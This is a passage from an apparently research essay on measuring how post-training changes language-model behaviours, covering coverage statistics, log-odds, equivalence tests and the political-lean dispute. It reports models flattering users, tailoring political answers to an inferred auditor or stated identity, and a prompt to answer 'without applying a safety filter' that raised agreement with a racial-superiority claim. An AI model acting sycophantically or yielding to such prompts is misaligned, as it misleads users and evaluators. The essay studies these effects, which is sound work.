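The untargeted behaviour differs in 2,300 pairs, more than either of the others, but the response that shows it wins almost half the time, so the comparisons hardly discourage it. Responses with the rare behaviour lose 90% of the time, as do those with the targeted behaviour, but the rare behaviour differs in only 50 pairs. The last column shows how one-sided the choices are, regardless of how many pairs differ.

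Researchers also need to check whether the prompts elicit the behaviour in the settings that matter. A score from ordinary conversations is weak evidence about tool use, so each setting needs its own score. For reinforcement learning, they should sample the starting model's responses to some of the training prompts. If the behaviour never appears in those responses, the reward can't penalise it.

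The labels need checking against a hand-labelled sample. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in the HH data are refusals, which is implausibly high. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) puts the share in the same dataset at roughly 0.1%. The two papers must be counting very different things as refusals, so a coverage score for refusal would depend heavily on the definition used.

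Equal totals can also hide strong preferences. Suppose raters choose the refusal in 500 pairs with dangerous requests and reject it in 500 pairs with harmless ones. The overall score is zero, although the model learns a good deal from the data about when to refuse. Scoring groups of similar prompts separately would reveal both preferences.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that response length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the response's position. A habit that mostly appears in long answers could therefore get a positive score only because raters like long answers. The score would still be useful for prediction, but recalculating it on pairs of similar length helps show whether length is the cause. If the developer used a reward model, a regression like Revel and colleagues' can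 show whether that model learned the raters' preference for length.

### How well coverage predicts change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction on Dolci, Olmo 3's public post-training data. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the responses, grouped related features, and measured how much more often each group appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones. To remove general effects such as length, they compared each part of the dataset with the rest. They kept only differences with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

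They then compared the responses of a Llama 3.1 8B model before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, while predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which is often too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably. The method also showed that some chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after DPO.

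These are good results, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the results don't show how well the scores predict behaviour in new settings. A few large changes in style could also account for much of the 90%.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) had a language model name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 training pairs. It then did the same for pairs of answers to new prompts, one from before DPO and one from after. Differences that were common in the training pairs were also common between the old and new answers. However, a list of three differences will often leave out a subtle behaviour such as mild flattery.

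Both results are correlations. Setting the coverage deliberately gives stronger evidence. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. In HH and UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances, and training on them had fairly little effect on the models' stances. The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was always the chosen one, DPO raised by 0.53 the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would support immigration. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of its divergence penalty. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a change, because the algorithm and the size of its penalty matter too.

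In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied which questions the training data covered. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They divided the questions into two sets and trained three base models on paraphrases of one set, varying the share of training answers that matched one group's view from 0% to 100%. On the covered questions, the models' answers became more one-sided than the training data. On the other questions, they moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off when one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

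The same experiments show why it matters which answer the preference data favours. Liu and colleagues started with 11 Llama checkpoints whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, as the formula for ideal RLHF predicts when neither answer has a higher average reward. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all of them close to an even split, because the effect of SFT depends on how often the behaviour appears in the examples.

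### Comparing changes from different starting points

Once the scores are on record, researchers can test every behaviour on matched checkpoints. Each checkpoint should get the same prompts, sampling settings and answer format, and the judge shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a response. The format needs to match because it can change the result. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models exaggerated the imbalance in the data much less when they reasoned before answering. Researchers should compare the preference-tuned model with the SFT model, because SFT alone can cause large changes, as it did in Li and colleagues' Pythia models.

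Suppose the three behaviours in the table above change as follows, with 1,000 independent responses from each checkpoint:

| Behaviour | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds | 95% interval for log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 40% | 10% | −30 | −1.79 | −2.03 to −1.55 |
| Untargeted | 30% | 27% | −3 | −0.15 | −0.34 to 0.05 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.5% | −1.5 | −1.40 | −2.38 to −0.42 |

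The rare behaviour hardly changes in percentage points, but it could not have fallen by more than 2 points however well the training worked. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and on this scale the rare behaviour changes almost as much as the targeted one. Its odds fall to about a quarter of their original value, while the odds of the targeted behaviour fall to a sixth. The odds of the untargeted behaviour fall by only 14%.

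Under the formula for ideal RLHF, the change in a behaviour's log-odds on a single prompt depends on $\beta$ and on the rewards of responses with and without the behaviour, but not on its starting rate. The change in percentage points also depends on the starting rate, which is a reason to prefer log-odds here.

This advantage can disappear when researchers pool different prompts. Suppose a behaviour starts at 90% on half the prompts and at 10% on the other half, and its log-odds fall by 1 on every prompt. The overall rate falls from 50% to about 40%, a change of only −0.39 in log-odds. A logistic regression with a separate baseline for each prompt or group of prompts avoids most of this problem.

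Percentage points are still the better measure of the effect on users. In 1,000 conversations, training prevents about 300 cases of the targeted behaviour and 15 of the rare one. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether the training signal affected the two behaviours differently.

It is then possible to test whether the changes depend on coverage. The coverage score $C$ has the same drawback as percentage points, since it is always small for a rare behaviour. With changes in log-odds, the last column of the coverage table is a better predictor. For each behaviour $k$, the regression is

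$$\Delta_k = a + b\,\log\frac{n_{C,k}}{n_{R,k}} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in log-odds, $a$ is any shift that all the behaviours share and $\varepsilon_k$ is the part that coverage doesn't explain. If coverage matters, $b$ should be positive. Behaviours with more precise measurements should get more weight, and adding 0.5 to each count prevents zeros from making the logarithm infinite.

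The three invented behaviours fit this pattern, but a real test needs many more. With 30 behaviours, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant. The behaviours should also be reasonably distinct, because five tests of flattery aren't five independent observations. Even a strong correlation could have another cause, such as developers collecting more data for behaviours that are easy to change.

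### Behaviours close to zero

A *floor effect* occurs when a behaviour is already so rare that a test can't detect a further fall. With 100 responses per checkpoint instead of 1,000, the rare behaviour would appear about twice before training, and there would be a 61% chance of not seeing it at all afterwards. If the counts were two and zero, adding the usual 0.5 to each would give a change of −1.63 in log-odds, with an interval from −4.7 to 1.4. This is compatible with almost complete removal, no change or a large increase. The same problem occurs at the ceiling, when nearly every response shows the behaviour.

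Sampling more responses makes a change in the behaviour's rate easier to detect, and so does using prompts that elicit the behaviour more often. But choosing prompts because the SFT model misbehaved on them creates a false improvement. Suppose the model flatters the user 20% of the time on every prompt. If a researcher samples one response per prompt, keeps the prompts that produced flattery and tests the next checkpoint on those, the rate will seem to fall from 100% to about 20% even if training changed nothing. To avoid this, the researcher should sample new responses from the SFT model on the chosen prompts and use those as the baseline.

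### Repeated training runs and many tests

The intervals in the table describe two particular checkpoints. They don't include the variation that would come from repeating the training with a different *random seed*, which affects the order of the data and other random choices. Supporting a claim about a training method therefore takes several runs, and the number of runs limits the precision more than the number of responses does. If three runs changed the log-odds of the untargeted behaviour by −0.05, −0.15 and −0.25, the average would be −0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.10. Sampling millions of responses from each model wouldn't make this interval much narrower.

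Some behaviours vary more between runs than others. Glass and colleagues repeated one RLHF run five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports that some cognitive biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Public checkpoints usually come from a single run, so testing one tells you more about that model than about its training recipe.

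Testing many behaviours can also produce false positives. If a researcher tests 40 behaviours that haven't changed and accepts any p-value below 0.05, an average of two will appear to have changed. When the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 here. This strict threshold will also miss some real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant, and is often better for choosing which behaviours to investigate further. The regression on coverage is a single test, so it doesn't need either correction.

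Two behaviours should also be compared by testing the difference between their changes, not by checking whether each change is significant. In the example, the targeted and rare behaviours both fell significantly and the untargeted one didn't. A direct comparison shows that the targeted behaviour fell more than the untargeted one, by between 1.33 and 1.96 in log-odds, but it can't establish whether the targeted or the rare behaviour fell more.

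### Showing that a behaviour did not change

"No significant change" could mean that the behaviour stayed the same or that the test was too imprecise to detect a change. An *equivalence test* distinguishes between these possibilities. Researchers set a margin in advance for changes too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out any change outside it. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the change has to lie within the margin.

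Suppose we count the untargeted behaviour as persisting if its log-odds change by no more than 0.25 in either direction. Starting from 30%, this allows a final rate between about 25% and 35.5%. With 1,000 responses per checkpoint, the 90% interval for the change in log-odds runs from −0.31 to 0.02. The interval includes zero, so the change isn't significant, but it also extends below −0.25, so the test can't establish that the behaviour persisted. The evidence is insufficient to conclude either that the behaviour changed or that it persisted.

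With 10,000 independent responses and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between −0.20 and −0.10. The fall would be statistically significant, but the test would also show that it was too small to matter. A claim that the behaviour persists requires evidence that any change is too small to matter, whether or not the change is statistically significant.

Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, describe the changes after training on UltraFeedback as minimal, yet one method, SimPO, raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. They had described a shift of 0.38 during SFT as particularly large. Perhaps 0.27 is unimportant for their purposes, but without a stated margin, readers can't tell how large a change still counts as minimal.

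### Swapping datasets between models

Matched checkpoints show when a behaviour changed but not always where it came from, because a tendency may be present in the base model yet appear only after the model has learned to answer questions. Itzhak and colleagues separated inherited biases from those introduced by fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, a design they call *cross-tuning*.

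Suppose model A shows a bias in 40% of its answers after training on one dataset and 36% after training on another, while model B shows it in 15% and 12%. Changing the base model changes the rate by about 25 points, but changing the dataset changes it by only 3 or 4, so the bias depends mostly on the base model. If the rates were instead 40% and 12% for A, and 38% and 10% for B, the bias would depend mostly on the dataset. A dataset might also increase the bias in one model but not the other, in which case neither the base model nor the dataset is enough to explain the bias by itself.

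Itzhak and colleagues trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds per combination. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias.

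Models built on the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with the *silhouette score*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when items separate more clearly into groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. Even 0.104 is low, so the base model leaves much of the variation unexplained.

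In one test of belief bias, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, which is close to no bias. After training on their usual instruction data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones, so the base models must have differed in some way that their own scores didn't show. Without the swap, the instruction data would have appeared to create both biases.

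The experiment can't show what that difference was, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which may limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. LoRA is a less likely explanation for the result, though, because Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had trained without it gave a similar one. The grouping covers all 32 biases at once, so some individual biases could still come mainly from the instruction data. Analysing each bias separately would show which.

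More importantly, this was instruction tuning, a form of SFT, so it isn't evidence that preference tuning leaves cognitive biases unchanged. To test that, researchers could train each of two SFT models on the same two preference datasets, ideally ones with very different coverage scores for those biases.

### Implanting a known change

Another way to establish the cause is to give a model a new behaviour, train it further and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Because the researchers know exactly what they changed, they don't have to guess where it came from. Glass and colleagues did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and, separately, give shorter answers when asked to be brief. They then trained copies of each model with either SFT or RLHF. To measure how much of a change survived, they calculated

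$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{original level} - \text{level after training}}{\text{original level} - \text{level after implanting}}$$

A share of 100% means that training left the change fully in place, and 0% means that the model returned to its original behaviour. The averages over the five models were:

| Measure | Original | After implanting | After SFT | After RLHF | Kept after SFT | Kept after RLHF |
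|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 31% | 98% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 | 73% | 103% |

On average, RLHF barely affected either change, while SFT reversed most of the loss of refusals. The models differed widely, though. After SFT, the three Llama models kept all of their brevity, but SOLAR 10.7B lost it completely, and its refusal rate rose slightly above the original.

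Control runs on the original models make the results more convincing. The same RLHF training shortened the original models' answers only to 96 tokens on average, so RLHF alone can't explain why the modified models' answers fell to 59. SFT hardly changed refusal rates in most of the original models, so its large effect on the modified ones shows them returning towards their earlier behaviour.

The results don't show that RLHF generally preserves behaviours that SFT removes. The SFT data contained written refusals for the models to imitate. In RLHF, the models were given only prompts from the HH dataset, so they could learn to refuse only if they happened to refuse and got a higher reward for it. Each run generated roughly 107,000 responses. If only 0.1% of the prompts warranted a refusal, as Glass and colleagues' estimate implies, a model that refused 6% of the time would have produced only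 six or seven refusals to those prompts. RLHF also used a learning rate ten times smaller and fewer than half as many steps. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods.

The share of an implanted change that survives training can also mislead when the change is small. Qwen3 14B kept only 29% of its implanted brevity after SFT, but its answers had originally averaged 31 tokens, and SFT lengthened the shortened answers by only about 10 tokens.

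A stronger test of coverage would keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data. Researchers could implant two behaviours in the same model, then train one copy on pairs that discourage only the first behaviour and another copy on pairs that discourage only the second. If each behaviour faded mainly in the copy trained against it, the difference would likely be due to coverage. Varying the share of relevant pairs from 0% to 10% would show how much coverage is needed to correct a behaviour. Implanted behaviours may be easier or harder to remove than those a model learned naturally, so this experiment would complement tests on ordinary checkpoints.

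### A checkpoint plan written in advance

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example of a plan with fixed criteria. They hypothesize that stressed or distressed raters may prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation, and that preference tuning could pass this preference on to models. They have not yet run the pilot.

The pilot would compare the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B on 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma and loss, loneliness, neutral questions, and ambiguous safety cases. Each checkpoint would answer every prompt five times. The main prediction is that validating language will increase more on the prompts about distress than on the neutral ones, whereas a general rise in warmth would affect both.

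Several rules set in advance limit how freely the researchers can choose a convenient result later. They will drop any measure that doesn't agree well enough with independent labels. Planned comparisons use the SFT model as the baseline. The difference between distress and neutral prompts has to vary between checkpoints by more than 0.3 standard deviations and remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. A negative result would mean only that these measures didn't detect the pattern in these models.

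The sample of 100 distress prompts and 50 neutral ones may be too small for these criteria. If the effect size is measured relative to how much the change varies from prompt to prompt, its standard error would be about 0.17. An effect would then have to exceed about 0.34 to be significant even before the correction, so the pilot could easily miss one just above the 0.3 threshold. The plan also has no equivalence test, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk still have to specify the statistical models before they collect data.

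Even a positive result wouldn't show that stressed raters were responsible, because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used in Tülu 3's DPO stage and wrote some of the SFT responses. The pilot can test whether the measures work and whether validating language increased during preference tuning. Testing whether rater stress was the cause would require records of what raters had seen and how their choices changed over time, or an experiment that varied their working conditions.

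### What outsiders cannot test

Many developers release only a finished model. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a bias in the finished model existed before post-training. If the SFT checkpoint is also missing, they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Comparing successive products, as Hofmann and colleagues did with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, doesn't solve this problem.

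Nobody outside the company can calculate a coverage score without the preference data. If a behaviour persists, the comparisons may have left it out, or they may have discouraged it without success. These causes need different fixes, but they can look identical in the finished model. Public datasets are a poor substitute unless the company used them.

Outsiders with a model's weights can still run some causal experiments. They can implant a behaviour and train the model further, or run a dataset swap on public base models. These experiments show what a training method can do, which may differ from what happened when the company trained its own model. Fully open projects such as Olmo, Marin and Apertus allow a closer look because they publish data from their training as well as the final models.

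A developer that can't release its preference data could still publish the counts $n_C$ and $n_R$ for a list of behaviours, along with the labelling instructions and the kinds of prompt in the sample. If it also gave outsiders access to the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints, they could test whether coverage predicts the changes in behaviour between the two.

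## Does a pattern that survives training come from the test?

An outsider who finds an unwanted pattern in a finished model, and can't see the preference data, may suspect the test. After all, the developer had every reason to remove a real problem. Written out, the argument is:

1. If the model really had this unwanted tendency, training would have removed it.
2. Training did not remove the pattern.
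3. Therefore the test produces the pattern.

An equivalence test can support the second premise. The first premise is much weaker, because it depends on whether the training signal covered the tendency. A developer can dislike a behaviour without having collected comparisons that discourage it. GPT-4o, for example, was sycophantic even though OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy.

A more careful first premise is that training probably removes a tendency if the comparisons discourage it in the settings where it occurs. With this premise, the argument applies only to behaviours that the comparisons cover well. Even for those, it makes a surviving pattern more likely to be an artefact of the test but doesn't prove that it is one.

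### How much persistence counts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $A$ mean that the pattern is an artefact, $R$ that it reflects a real tendency, and $S$ that it survives training. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(R\mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid R)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of an artefact before anyone looks at the effect of training. The second compares how well the two explanations predict persistence. Suppose the initial odds are even, and an artefact persists with probability 0.95 because training seldom fixes a flaw in a test. The result then depends on whether training targeted the behaviour:

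| | Training targeted it | Training did not target it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an artefact persists | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a real tendency persists | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of the two | 4.75 | 1.06 |
| Chance of an artefact, given persistence | 83% | 51% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measured. With them, persistence is fairly good evidence of an artefact in the first case and very weak evidence in the second. Someone who thinks training is as likely to have targeted the behaviour as not should give a real tendency a 55% chance of persisting, so a pattern that does persist has a 63% chance of being an artefact.

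The starting probability also matters. If earlier evidence suggests only a 20% chance that the pattern is an artefact of the test, surviving training raises that chance to 54% for a targeted behaviour and 21% for an untargeted one.

A developer could replace the invented 0.20 with an estimate from other behaviours that had similar coverage scores and were measured by reliable tests. The 0.95 also needs checking, especially when the comparison starts from a base model, because SFT changes how a model handles questions and answer formats. If an artefact had only a 0.60 chance of surviving that change, then finding that an untargeted behaviour persisted would lower the chance that it was an artefact to 40%.

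### Errors in the other direction

Persistence also does not prove that a pattern reflects a deep-seated tendency, because test artefacts persist too. In the untargeted case above, the pattern is still slightly more likely than not to be an artefact.

A pattern that disappears after training can also mislead. With the numbers for a targeted behaviour, a real tendency disappears 80% of the time and an artefact 5% of the time, so a pattern that disappears has a 94% chance of having been real. But this assumes that training doesn't change how the model responds to the test itself. A model might learn to reply that it has no political opinions whenever a prompt looks like a questionnaire. The political lean it had shown on the test would then disappear even if the questionnaire's format had caused it. If artefacts disappear half the time for reasons like this, the 94% falls to 62%.

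Even when the tendency was real, its disappearance from one test doesn't show that training removed it. The model that stated no opinions might still write slanted essays. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that stereotyping varied from task to task.

### Checks that separate the two explanations

If a pattern survives training, that is often weak evidence about whether it is real or an artefact of the test, because we would expect it to survive in either case. A more useful check is to change something that should affect the pattern only if it is an artefact, or only if it is real.

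| Check | Result that would favour an artefact | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the questions | The pattern disappears or reverses although the meaning is the same | A paraphrase may alter the meaning, or every version may share a flaw |
| Change the order of the options | Answers follow a position or letter, whatever the content | After averaging over orders, random answers look like moderate ones |
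| Allow open answers | The pattern disappears when the model can qualify its answer | A general habit of hedging can hide a real tendency |
| Score the answers a second way | The pattern appears under only one method | Both methods may make the same error |
| Add control items | The pattern also appears where the tendency should have no effect | The tendency may affect the control items after all |
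| Look at realistic tasks | The pattern is absent from work that people ask for | The tasks may have format effects of their own |
| Train directly against the pattern | The behaviour falls in other settings, but the test score does not | The correction may not have spread to the test's format |

The persistence argument assumes that training covered the behaviour, and the last check supplies that coverage. If the score falls, researchers still need to test the model on prompts unlike those in training, because it may only have learned to recognise the test.

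A single good check can outweigh persistence. If a result is four times as likely with an artefact as with a real tendency, it would raise a 51% chance of an artefact to 81%. Several results can be combined in this way only if they are independent, and results from two paraphrases of the same badly worded question are not.

### The Political Compass

Researchers have used most of these checks in a dispute about whether language models lean to the left. Much of the evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent chooses between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10. Chat models usually score as left-libertarian.

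Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the options without insisting on a choice, about a quarter of even the most compliant model's answers were invalid, and four models never gave a valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 were refusals.

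Some models chose an option when told to, and some threats also worked, such as a warning that the user would lose their job. The two GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers under any of the prompts. So a researcher comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on this test could see a left-leaning score disappear without learning whether GPT-4's writing leaned left.

Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" or "perspective" instead of its "opinion". They tested the two models that had given the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14. GPT-3.5's two most distant results were −1.5 and −3.2 on the economic axis, and −1.9 and −4.4 on the social axis. The exact position was therefore unreliable, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter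 with all ten wordings.

### A shift in politics or a shift towards disagreement?

Röttger and colleagues also had the two models write short pieces, such as a blog post, about each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model is free to stay neutral.

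Röttger and colleagues describe the change as a move towards right-leaning and libertarian answers, but a general move towards disagreement could explain most of it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 25 statements on the social axis as right-wing and 10 as left-wing, so a model that disagrees more will tend to look more libertarian whatever the topic. On the economic axis, 11 of 16 changes were towards the right, as calculated from the published percentages. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time.

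A habit of disagreeing, which Braun found in several models, might also explain the original left lean, but only for one of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested. They count 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the test. On their scale from −2 to 2, a model that agreed with everything would score about 0.26, which is on the right, so a habit of agreeing can't explain a left-wing score. Constant disagreement would give −0.26 and constant strong disagreement −0.52. Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42, which is within that range. The other five models scored between −1.10 and −1.23, so they must have been responding to what the statements said.

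### Changing the order, the wording and the questionnaire

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. They also reversed the order of the options, the labels that stood for them, or both. A model that always picks the first option can get a social score of 4.36 in one order, but it scores zero on average over all four arrangements. (Debevc and colleagues give that 4.36 as an authoritarian score for constant strong disagreement, which conflicts with Törnberg and Schimmel's classification. The size of the effect matters more here than its direction.)

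After this averaging, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. Gemma 3 27B's most probable answer was left-leaning on 71% of the economic statements and libertarian on 70% of the social ones, where chance would give 50%. The 1-billion-parameter version scored exactly 50% on both. Its overall position was near the centre only because its answers had no consistent relation to the statements, so a score of zero on this test can mean either moderate views or no usable answer.

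Other features of the test mattered too. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One version of the prompt told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this increased agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, but it also increased agreement with a statement in favour of astrology, which serves as a control here, by 1.20 steps. This suggests that much of the change came from a greater willingness to accept any statement in the prompt, rather than from a hidden prejudice.

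Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, dealt with this willingness in the scoring. They combined the Political Compass with political questions from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version that expressed the opposite political view. The bias score is

$$\frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

where $A_R$ and $D_R$ are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and $A_L$ and $D_L$ are the same for left-wing ones. A model that agrees with everything scores zero. A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and rejects 10%, while agreeing with 50% of right-wing ones and rejecting 30%, scores −0.25.

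Faulborn and colleagues asked the questions in ten ways, nine of which let the models answer in their own words. The instruction-tuned models still leaned left, though GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both questionnaires, but further on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey, so the choice of questionnaire exaggerated its lean. The classifier that sorted the answers was accurate when its confidence was high, but the researchers discarded about a third of the answers because its confidence was too low. If the discarded answers were mostly vague or balanced, leaving them out would make the models look more opinionated than they were.

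The base models scored close to zero, which suggests that the lean appeared during training. However, a base model may score near zero for the same reason as the smallest Gemma model, and one version of Llama 2 switched from left to right depending on how the question began. The comparison therefore can't show whether training created the lean or only made the answers consistent enough to reveal it.

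Having a model write first and choose afterwards didn't remove the lean either. When Debevc and colleagues did this in English, average scores moved 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, although both changes were within the margin of error and only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. They checked the scoring by comparing each model's chosen option with the position stated in its text. The two agreed in 95% of the cases where both were clear, but in only 75% for the smallest model.

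### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel found a different reason to doubt that these tests measure a fixed position. They gave six models 500 US opinion survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had about an eighth of the effect, partly because most of the models' answers were already closer to the Democrats'.

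When the researchers asked the models who was probably sending the questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. The models also usually said this person wanted to hear the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the standard score partly reflects sycophancy towards an imagined academic.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence that models adapt to a stated identity. On the 30 most partisan questions, describing the user as an ordinary American moved the answers to the right by only 0.035 on the researchers' measure, while describing the user as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If the lean came mostly from the model imagining an academic, describing the user as an ordinary American should have moved the answers further, although the prompt still mentioned a survey.

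Whether this effect is an artefact of the test depends on the claim. The effect undermines the claim that a model has the same political position in every conversation. But a tendency to adapt political answers to the user also affects people outside the test, so it is a different but real deviation.

### Referendums and writing tasks

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares eight leading models on two forced-choice Swiss tests. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with politicians, and the other was a set of 48 national referendums, where the models read a short official summary and voted yes or no. On Smartvote, the models mostly agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. In the referendums, five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party, and their Smartvote positions did not predict how they voted.

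Forcing a choice can't by itself explain the left-wing result, because the referendum votes were also forced choices and did not lean left. The cause must involve something else about the questionnaire, such as its more abstract questions, or a real difference in how a model responds to principles and to specific measures. Barmettler also reduced the number of options from four to two, which affects the level of agreement with each party but is unlikely to explain why the ranking of the parties changed.

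Including both progressive and conservative proposals provided a useful control. Grok 4.20 voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral Large voted no on 78% and 88%. Both models would have looked conservative if most of the proposals had been progressive. Barmettler interprets their votes as resistance to change, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same result. Asking whether to keep the current law would separate the two explanations.

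The models may also have known the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorised results can't explain the shift to the centre, but a model that repeated them would agree most with the parties that had won most often. Some models had enough referendums after their release to allow a comparison, and their agreement with the voters was not significantly lower on those votes, though two of these models had only eight.

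Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, looked for political leanings in the kinds of text people often ask chatbots to write. They took 3,916 requests for essays, articles, poems and other texts from real conversations and replaced the topic of each with one of 212 political issues. With neutral wording, each of eight models took one position in at least half its texts on more than 70% of the issues, though that position was often neutral. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models' positions were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters' opinions.

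This is the strongest evidence against the idea that forced choice alone creates the lean, because the models could write balanced texts and on many issues did. However, it is limited to 20 issues and models from 2024. The format of a writing task can also affect the result, since a song about a topic will probably praise it more than an essay would. Human readers' judgements provide another check. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people perceived a leftward slant in various models' answers, although they preferred neutral ones.

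### When format and tendency both matter

Tam suggests that the left lean earlier research found in models may be an artefact of forced-choice questions. A model that must either agree or disagree that companies need more regulation can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B completed Tam's 84 sentences with balanced text, so its answers to a questionnaire might happen to match progressive positions without reflecting a political orientation.

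This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Tam's experiment doesn't test it directly. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B's open answers with questionnaire results that other researchers had obtained, mostly from other models. Giving the same model both kinds of question would be a fairer test. Röttger and colleagues included this model among the eight they tested in *IssueBench*, and found that it mostly took one side on 100 of the 212 issues. At most 25 of those concerned crimes or hateful ideologies, on which a one-sided answer is appropriate. Balanced completions of 84 sentences evidently don't guarantee balance in essays and articles.

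Tam's control item also suggests another explanation for the balanced text. When asked about the best way to cook a steak, the base model recommended searing it, while the tuned model began by calling the choice "a matter of personal preference". Tam treats the two answers as similar because both give practical advice. But if the tuned model hedges even about steak, its hedging about abortion may come from a general style rather than political neutrality.

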